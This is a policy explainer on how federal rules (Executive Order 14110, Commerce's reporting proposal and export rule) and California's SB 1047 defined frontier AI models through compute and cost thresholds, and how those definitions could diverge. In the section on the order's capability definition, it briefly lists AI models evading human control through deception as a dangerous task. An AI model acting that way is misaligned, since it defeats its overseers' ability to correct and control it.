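# Diverging federal and state definitions of frontier AI models, from SB 1047 to 2026

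## How a compute threshold decides which models a law covers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, the kind used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A law aimed at them needs a definition so that developers can tell whether the law covers their models. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's legislature used the same figure in 2024 in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Both measures let officials change the 10^26 figure later.

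If the federal government and California start from the same compute threshold but can each change it, a model might count as a frontier model under one definition but not the other. Its status might also change between when the developer orders its chips and when it finishes training. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado expects that legal definitions of frontier models may drift further apart over time and wants Congress to address the risk.

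Laws can differ in which models they cover and in what they require of developers. Two laws may cover the same models but impose different duties. For example, one might require a confidential report to a federal department and the other a published safety plan. Diverging definitions are a concern because they affect coverage, and a developer whose models fall outside a law's definition has no duties under that law.

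### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model as word fragments called tokens and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A compute threshold compares that total with a fixed value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, describes any threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds the value gets more scrutiny.

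The total differs from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40 percent of full speed, a developer would need roughly 100,000 A100s to reach 10^26 operations in three months.

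A developer can also work out the figure on paper, before buying anything. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain the six. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about four. Take a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens of text (17 trillion). Multiplying out gives 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens the same model comes to 0.96 × 10^26 and stays under it.

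N includes only the parameters that are active for a given token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a fraction of the network. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active for each token, training on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, and the model would fall far below the threshold despite its size.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation. That gap of about 6 percent is large enough to put the 16-trillion-token model over the threshold. Estimates from chip counts and running time can differ from the formula by as much as a factor of two, and the field has no standard method. Heim and Koessler think these details hardly matter, because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. They are probably right about the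 leading companies, which will soon be well past any threshold they are near, but the details matter more for a smaller developer whose one big model lands close to 10^26.

Lawmakers also have to settle which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on bulk text. They point out that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent and that other companies repeat it many times on the same base model. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, according to the text on the California Department of Technology's website. The choice used to make little difference, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20 percent of its compute in post-training. A developer with that split and 0.9 × 10^26 operations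 of pre-training would end at about 1.1 × 10^26. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would then cover the model if it counted post-training, but not if it counted only pre-training.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers could have used other measures. *The California Report* lists properties of the developer, such as its headcount; the cost of building the model; the model's test scores; and its impact, such as its number of users. Much of the case for compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, which is when they need to know whether a rule about securing the model during training applies to them. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release.

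Developers can estimate a model's training compute with confidence before training begins, though perhaps not as early as the phrase "known in advance" suggests. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate is very uncertain three to twelve months before the training run, while the developer plans its data centres. The developer becomes highly confident only when it commits its chips to a settled design, between two weeks and a few days before the run.

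The other attraction is that outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle. Cloud companies that rent out chips already record how many a customer used and for how long, and they could confirm a total without seeing the model's design or data. *The California Report* illustrates the value of outside checks with an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope and widely reported nothing. It cautions, however, that checking compute may require someone to monitor the computing resources that developers use. Erben and colleagues write that a regulator can ask for two independent estimates and look for a mismatch, but a developer that falsifies both consistently could escape notice unless the regulator, or someone it trusts, gets access to the hardware.

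A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model, all else equal. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so the threshold excludes most start-ups and university groups.

### What compute misses

Lawmakers care about risk, which compute measures only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy". They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would use tests of those models to decide which precautions developers must take.

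Better algorithms make compute a weaker proxy for capability over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six, but its estimates range from one (no improvement) to fifty. At a factor of six, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce this year takes about 1.7 × 10^25 next year. At a factor of two, it takes 5 × 10^25. In both cases, next year's model has the same ability but falls below a 10^26 threshold.

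Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it. Reasoning models perform many operations on each question, trying out long chains of steps before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth in this use of compute would derail governance based on training-compute thresholds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that smaller models can match larger ones if they get enough compute at the time of use. However, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) note in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, that for any fixed amount of compute per question, the model with more training still tends to do better. Ranking models by training compute therefore remains somewhat informative, even as the capability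 associated with a particular amount of training compute changes.

The ranking also has exceptions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because the company had shifted its effort to post-training. Developers can also produce a highly capable model with a low compute count through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

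Heim and Koessler show why it is unclear whether regulators should keep lowering the compute threshold. If experience shows that models above the threshold are fairly harmless, it should go up. Cheaper computing also brings smaller developers above a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it and spare them the burden. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, so the threshold would rise with the largest training runs.

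Two governments with different aims can set very different thresholds within a year, even if neither is mistaken about the facts. Suppose both start at 10^26 operations. One wants to hold capability constant and assumes that algorithms become twice as efficient each year, so after a year it lowers its threshold to 5 × 10^25. The other wants to follow the largest training runs, whose compute grows about fivefold a year, so it raises its threshold to 5 × 10^26. Only the first government's law would then cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

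### How a definition changes

A legislature can always change the definition by passing a new statute. This is slow, but a statute has democratic backing and is harder to attack in court than an agency's rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this with authorising an agency to fill in or revise the definition. Agencies have more technical expertise and face fewer political hurdles, but a federal agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, and wait at least 30 days after the final rule before it takes effect. Going from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of major rules can add months. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause.

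An agency that sets a compute threshold also needs clear authority to do so. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended federal courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency with express power to set a threshold is probably safe, but one that infers the power from general language is now more exposed to a lawsuit.

A president can sign, amend or revoke an executive order quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress, and a successor can undo it just as fast. An order can also leave the details to an agency, as Executive Order 14110 did with the Department of Commerce.

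Lawmakers can instead write a definition that updates automatically. SB 1047 did this in a modest way by adjusting its dollar amounts for inflation. A formula could go further and set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could not plan around a number that depends on their rivals, and that a leading company might time its disclosures to move the threshold.

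Finally, falling prices can change which models are covered without any official action. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. Suppose a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs $150 million today. Two years later the same run would cost about $75 million, and a law with a $100 million cost floor would no longer cover the model, even though it would be no smaller and, with better algorithms, may well be more capable.

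A compute threshold can become outdated as hardware improves, as happened with export controls on supercomputers. *Legal Considerations* recounts that US rules in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded that speed. The Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly, and eventually the unit of measurement became useless.

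The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Frequent revisions can disrupt developers' plans, since training runs take two to six months and the threshold can change during one. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers can plan.

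### Preemption and federal floors

When federal and state definitions differ, a developer ordinarily has to comply with both laws unless federal law preempts, or displaces, the state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, and courts will set aside a state rule that conflicts with a federal statute. An executive order with no statute behind it generally cannot preempt state law.

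Congress also decides how much room to leave the states. A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. Under a single national standard, states may not add to the federal rule, which is broadly how nutrition labels on packaged food work. If Congress set a floor at 10^26 operations, California could still regulate models trained with 10^25 operations, and developers would still have two definitions to track. A single national standard would leave them with one definition, and would bind every state to the federal threshold even after it became outdated. If the preemption clause displaced state law only for models that meet the federal definition, states could still regulate a model just outside it.

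## The federal definition in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 identified powerful models by describing the dangerous things they could do and by setting a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce could revise the threshold but not the description. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later.

### The capability definition

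Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model". In export control, "dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many tasks. To meet the definition, a model must learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

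The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so one that can help people make nerve agents still meets the definition if its chatbot refuses questions about them.

This definition is closely tied to the risks, but a developer would struggle to apply it. "Tens of billions" has no exact lower limit, and a developer may learn only after releasing a model whether someone could "easily" modify it. Companies also had to start reporting when they planned a model, well before anyone could test it.

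### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they secured the training process and the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power.

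Section 4.2(b) supplied figures for use until Commerce wrote its own. The reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with links of more than 100 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

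The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. Section 4.2(b) gives no reason, but a likely reason is that these models are small compared with language models and directly relevant to the weapons risks in section 3(k).

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40 percent of full speed. Such a cluster would need roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. But about 100,000 A100s can finish a 10^26 run in three months, so a company could have to report a model without having to report the cluster it was trained on.

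The order does not make entirely clear how the capability definition and the compute thresholds fit together. The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) covers potential dual-use foundation models, but the interim thresholds apply to "any model" that exceeds them. The simplest reading is that compute was a proxy for capability, so a company above 10^26 operations had to report without first deciding whether its model was dangerous. On that reading, the two tests could give different results. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might be very good at finding software vulnerabilities and still not have to be reported. The rules might also cover a protein model with five billion parameters, if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations, even though it is too small to meet the definition in section 3(k) and probably too specialised.

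### Commerce's revision power

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for models and computing clusters subject to reporting, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not need their consent.

The order put few other limits on this power. The 90-day deadline applied to the reporting requirement, and section 4.2(b) set no deadline for the first technical conditions and no schedule for updating them. It set no upper or lower bound on the threshold and did not indicate whether the threshold should rise or fall. The conditions did not have to involve compute, so Commerce could have chosen a parameter count, a score on a dangerous-capability test, or some combination, as long as it could defend the choice as a technical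 condition.

New conditions set by Commerce under section 4.2(b) would have changed who had to report under section 4.2(a), but not the definition in section 3(k). The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that supply the national defence. Commerce could use the threshold to decide which companies to question, but section 4.2(b) did not let it require them to take safety precautions.

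Section 4.2(c) separately let the Secretary of Commerce set and revise the technical conditions for a planned rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Secretary did not have to consult any named official. The interim test also used 10^26 operations, but it applied only if the training took place on a cluster that met the 10^20 standard. A foreign customer who reached 10^26 on 100,000 A100s would therefore have fallen outside it, while an American company doing the same would have had to report its model. Commerce could also have changed either rule's threshold without changing the other's, so the two federal thresholds could have diverged.

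Neither revision power required Commerce to consider state law. Section 4.2(b) names only federal officials. Under section 2, agencies were to take into account, where feasible, the views of industry, academics, civil society, labour unions, foreign allies and "other relevant organizations". A state agency might qualify as a relevant organization, but Commerce had no duty to consult one or to align its figure with a state's. In October 2023 there was little to align with, since California's legislators did not introduce SB 1047 until February 2024.

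### The September 2024 reporting proposal

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, then drafted a standing rule that would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. The proposal was published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

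Under the draft, an American company would email the Bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would reply with questions about the model's security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Once a company had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

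The Bureau kept the general threshold at 10^26 operations and left models trained mainly on biological data, which had a 10^23 threshold, to a separate survey. The draft also settled some counting questions the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and "training" includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training. However, the threshold applied to a "training run", and the draft did not expressly require developers to combine separate runs on the same model. A developer with 0.9 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 0.2 × 10^26 of later fine-tuning could have argued that neither run exceeded the threshold.

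The Bureau proposed larger changes for clusters, raising the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines sit in a single data centre. The higher threshold would have excluded some clusters covered by the order's interim test, such as a single-site cluster with 200-gigabit links. Dropping the location condition would have brought in others, such as a cluster spread over two neighbouring sites with 400-gigabit links.

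SB 1047, which California's legislature had passed two weeks earlier, used 100 gigabits per second in its definition of a cluster. The 200-gigabit cluster would therefore have counted in California but not under the federal proposal. The two definitions diverged before either text had taken effect, although both governments still used the 10^26 threshold for models. The difference probably mattered little, because anyone building a cluster of that size in 2024 would most likely have bought newer chips with faster links.

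The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the survey would take new respondents a total of about 5,000 hours a year. It noted that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected more companies to reach the thresholds as the technology advanced, but added that future updates "may limit" how many did. That suggests officials had a higher threshold in mind, at least for later, but the Bureau made the remark in an analysis of the costs to small businesses and did not commit to a change.

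The proposal also states that the rule had no "federalism implications", a phrase from a 1999 executive order that requires agencies to consult states about rules with substantial direct effects on them. Agencies routinely include such statements, and the Bureau gave no reasons for this one. As a result, the rulemaking, like Executive Order 14110, involved no formal consultation with the states.

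Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's database entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from mid-November, still listed the rule as a proposal. Commerce never issued a final version.

### The January 2025 export rule

Commerce used the 10^26 threshold again in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send a model's weights abroad if the developer kept them private and training took 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not under the revision power in section 4.2(b). The Bureau would normally refuse a licence, except for the United States' close partners, and companies based in those countries could often receive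 weights without one if they met security conditions.

The Bureau chose 10^26 largely because controls on models below that threshold would not have worked, even though it wrote that those models had already shown "concerning capabilities". Their weights were already stored around the world, and foreign suppliers offered similar models. This is a sensible basis for an export control, but it does not help much in deciding which developers should report to a government or publish a safety plan.

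Unlike the order's figure, the export threshold could move without a new decision to amend it. The rule exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. Put as a formula, the threshold was

T = max(10^26, M)

where M is the training compute needed, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. M could rise when someone released a better open model, but the rule did not let it fall as algorithms improved. Suppose a new open model performs at a level that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to reach. Closed models trained with less than that would then need no licence. If better methods later cut the requirement to 1.5 × 10^26, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26, so a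 developer would not find that a previously exempt model suddenly needed a licence.

In January 2025, the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold probably started at that figure. To raise it, officials would not have needed to write a new regulation each time M changed, but they would still have had to work out M, because the rule did not list the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. An exporter could rely on guidance from the Bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if these existed, or ask the Bureau to classify the model.

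The export rule also counted operations more broadly than the September proposal, though the same bureau issued both within four months and used the same threshold figure. It expressly counted fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and it covered distillation, which can produce a capable model with little compute. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the operations that generated the data counted too. If that other model's weights were private, the compute used to train it also counted. For example, a small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, entirely on the unpublished output of a private model that took 9 × 10^25, would have a total of at least 1.1 × 10^26 and need an export licence. Under the September proposal, the same training run would have been well below the threshold.

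Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Bureau, under the Trump administration, announced that Commerce had started to rescind it, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Commerce stopped enforcing the rule but did not complete the rescission. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March. The Bureau had said it planned to use that final rule to rescind parts of the export rule and put a simpler system in place.

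In May 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the export rule remained legally in effect, and another firm, Miller & Chevalier, noted in a mid-2026 review that Commerce had still not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations. A federal threshold of 10^26 was therefore still in the regulations, but Commerce was not applying it.

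### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and a week after the export rule took effect. The order had been in force for just under fifteen months. In that time Commerce had not replaced the interim technical conditions with its own, so the 10^26 reporting threshold was still an interim one when the order was revoked.

Revoking the order removed the capability definition in section 3(k), the interim thresholds and the instruction to update them. It also left the September proposal without the order it was meant to carry out. The export rule did not depend on the order, so it could remain in the regulations. Commerce also kept the Defense Production Act powers, delegated to it by a 2012 order, under which the Bureau had proposed to collect the reports. The Bureau could in principle have continued surveying AI companies, but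 it no longer had an instruction to do so or a federal definition of which models to ask about.

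## The covered model in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 imposed duties on the developers of "covered models". Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, about three months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The bill used the order's figure of 10^26 operations. The final bill kept that figure, but legislators rewrote most of the definition around it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between the introduced bill and the final one.

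### From expected performance to training cost

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It included models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. No agency could change the 10^26 figure.

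An earlier version of the compute test included the phrase "in 2024," which, read literally, might have limited the test to models trained that year. By May the phrase appeared only in the performance test, which covered a model if its developer could expect it to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This kept the capability threshold constant as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved each year, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would have been covered.

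The performance test made the bill less likely to become outdated, but it was also harder to apply. Many of the duties began before training, so a developer would have had to predict the benchmark scores of an untrained model. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the test would cover smaller models over time, and that many models would soon be trained with more than 10^26 operations anyway.

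Wiener responded by adding a minimum training cost. He announced it at a public meeting reported in Transformer's *Wiener*, where he said "We're not looking to cover startups". Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's outside sponsors, said there that the definition was aimed at a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

It is unclear whether any one organisation asked for the cost floor. Start-up founders and their investors applied the pressure, but Wiener presented the floor as his own response to it. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a letter to two prominent start-up investors, he attributed the floor to his commitment not to cover start-ups by accident. He added that neither firm had yet sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. In February, the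 Office of Senator Scott Wiener had already promised in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the duties would not apply to start-ups with "less potent models".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, removed the performance test and added the cost floor, so a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, blamed industry lobbying for the change from "or" to "and", and predicted that falling compute prices would soon make the cost floor the only test that mattered. But he expected the practical effect to be modest because the largest models would cost far more than $100 million.

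Wiener's July letter also defended the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. He described it as a clear way to exclude models that, on the evidence so far, could not cause catastrophic harm, since no publicly released model had used that much compute.

*Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz dated 2 August, called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But the floor applied to the compute for a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending all of it on one training run. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the bill at that stage set a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no cost floor.

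### Fine-tuned models

The bill also addressed who was responsible when one company modified another's model. Under the June 5 text, a company made a new model, rather than a derivative, if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent as much compute as the original training. To apply this rule, the company needed to know how much compute the original developer had used.

Later in June, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the old and new thresholds were similar. For one trained with 10^27, the old threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the new one.

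Under the new rule from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the original developer would remain responsible for a model while others added up to almost a third as much compute as the minimum for a covered model. The committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee safety over that range. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and guidance from OpenAI implying that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning can start to change a model's behaviour.

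In August, Wiener added a cost floor of $10 million for fine-tuning. Writing for another of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the floor was meant to protect people who build on open models. The amendments also made clear that a company had to do the full amount of fine-tuning itself. If two companies working independently each added 2 × 10^25 operations to the same open model, neither would become its developer.

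The definition changed as follows:

| Version | Test for a new model | When a fine-tuned model counted as new | Who could change the compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | No set amount | Legislature |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 25 percent of the original compute | Legislature |
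| Late June | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
| Final | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | GovOps, from 2027 |

The June committee amendments also made the definition more important by removing an exemption. Earlier versions had let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying that a covered model lacked dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to make this judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

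### The final definition

The Legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August 2024. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as enrolled, a developer would have used these steps until the end of 2026:

1. Work out the model's training compute. If it is 10^26 operations or less, go to step 3.
2. Estimate what that compute would cost at average market prices for cloud computing when training starts. If the answer is more than $100 million, the model is covered.
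3. Check whether the model is a fine-tuned version of a covered model. If it is not, or if the fine-tuning took less than 3 × 10^25 operations, it is not a covered model.
4. Estimate the cost of the fine-tuning compute at the average market price when fine-tuning starts. If the answer is more than $10 million, the model is a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it is the developer.

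The bill did not define "trained", and it defined fine-tuning only for models that were already covered. A developer that further trained a model that had started below 10^26 operations could therefore have been unsure whether the later training counted towards the total.

The cost in steps 2 and 4 was a market value and could differ from what the developer paid. If a training run takes 50 million chip-hours and the average rental price is $2.50 an hour, the cost under the bill is $125 million, even if the developer owns the chips and spends only $60 million running them. Salaries and data did not count. An early version of the cost floor used prices "at the time of training", which could change during a run of several months. The final text used prices at the start of training, so a developer would know the cost before the run began.

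Developers would have made their own reasonable estimate of the cost of training compute. The bill did not name a price index or explain how to treat discounts for large customers, and no agency had to approve the figure. A developer just above $100 million might have been able to argue that it was below the threshold, though the Attorney General could have disputed the estimate in court. The maximum fine for violations that caused harm was also based on market prices, at 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

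From 1 January 2026, the $100 million and $10 million thresholds would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. Inflation of 3 percent would have raised them to $103 million and $10.3 million. The index measures what households pay, so it would not have followed the price of computing.

The $10 million floor also seems to have created a gap. The bill made developers responsible for "covered model derivatives" as well as covered models, but it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, because Calvin describes the floor as a way to relieve small fine-tuners of duties, which did not require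 releasing the original developer from responsibility for the fine-tuned copies.

### GovOps's revision power

From 1 January 2027, developers would have followed the same steps with compute thresholds set by California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps). The June committee amendments created the power to revise the thresholds and gave it to a new Frontier Model Division. Wiener dropped the division in August after complaints about bureaucracy and moved the power to the existing GovOps.

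The committee wanted thresholds that could be lowered if smaller models became dangerous and raised if models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless.

The bill required GovOps to issue regulations updating both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". It also had to cover models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The June text had instead said "greatest risk", which would have suited a threshold that always covered only the few most dangerous models. Under "significant risk", GovOps could have covered many models or very few, depending on how many were dangerous.

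In developing the regulations, GovOps had to "take into account" three things:

- the compute used to train covered models identified as "reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm";
- "Similar thresholds used in federal law, guidance, or regulations" for managing models with such risks;
- "Input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community, and government entities".

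The first item concerned only models that were already covered, so GovOps would have learned little from it about dangerous models below the threshold. For those, GovOps would have had to rely on the scientific literature and outside advice.

The second item required GovOps to weigh federal thresholds, but not to adopt them. If Commerce had raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, GovOps would have had to consider that figure but could have kept 10^26. Other wording in the same section supports this reading. The section required GovOps's safety guidance and auditing rules to "be consistent with guidance issued by" the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it did not use those words for the compute thresholds.

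A federal threshold might also have had some weight as a "national standard" that the definition had to reflect. But the same clause mentioned international standards, and the European Union's AI Act used 10^25 operations, so GovOps could have cited the clause in support of either threshold.

Another provision stated that SB 1047 did not apply where federal law preempted it, which would have been true anyway. A federal reporting rule with a different threshold would not necessarily have preempted California's safety duties, and GovOps would not have had to adopt the federal threshold.

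Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, compared GovOps's discretion with the Commerce Department's power under Executive Order 14110. The two had a similar purpose, but GovOps had less freedom. Unlike Commerce, it had to keep basing its thresholds on compute, with one for initial training and another for fine-tuning. It also had to update both every year and consider federal thresholds.

GovOps's regulations would have needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models, a new nine-member body, to take effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, cybersecurity, and weapons of mass destruction. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Members could not have held a financial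 interest in a company the Board regulated, which would have ruled out shareholders of the largest developers. Whoever appointed a member could also have removed them, so a governor could have had considerable influence over the thresholds.

GovOps could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which the bill fixed in statute. The bill did not explicitly forbid the agency from changing them, but the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states the limit outright. The Assembly committee noted that legislators might have to lower the cost floor if training a dangerous model became cheap.

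This limit made it easier for GovOps to narrow the definition than to widen it. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If GovOps had lowered the threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have cost $50 million, and the bill would still not have covered it. If GovOps had raised the threshold to 10^27, the bill would no longer have covered a $500 million model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.

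Andreessen Horowitz complained in August that the revision power had no guardrails and would let the state regulate more and more start-ups. The Assembly committee had described the same power as "considerably constrained". The bill's standards were loose enough for GovOps to defend quite different compute thresholds, so the firm's complaint about discretion had some merit. Its worry about start-ups was weaker, because the cost floor would have excluded cheaper models whatever threshold GovOps chose.

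If GovOps had not adopted a regulation by 1 January 2027, the original thresholds of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have stayed in force until it did. The same would presumably have happened if the Board had rejected GovOps's first proposal. A delay could therefore have left developers with an outdated definition.

### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the central question was whether to base regulation on the cost and amount of computation used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He objected that the bill covered only "the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

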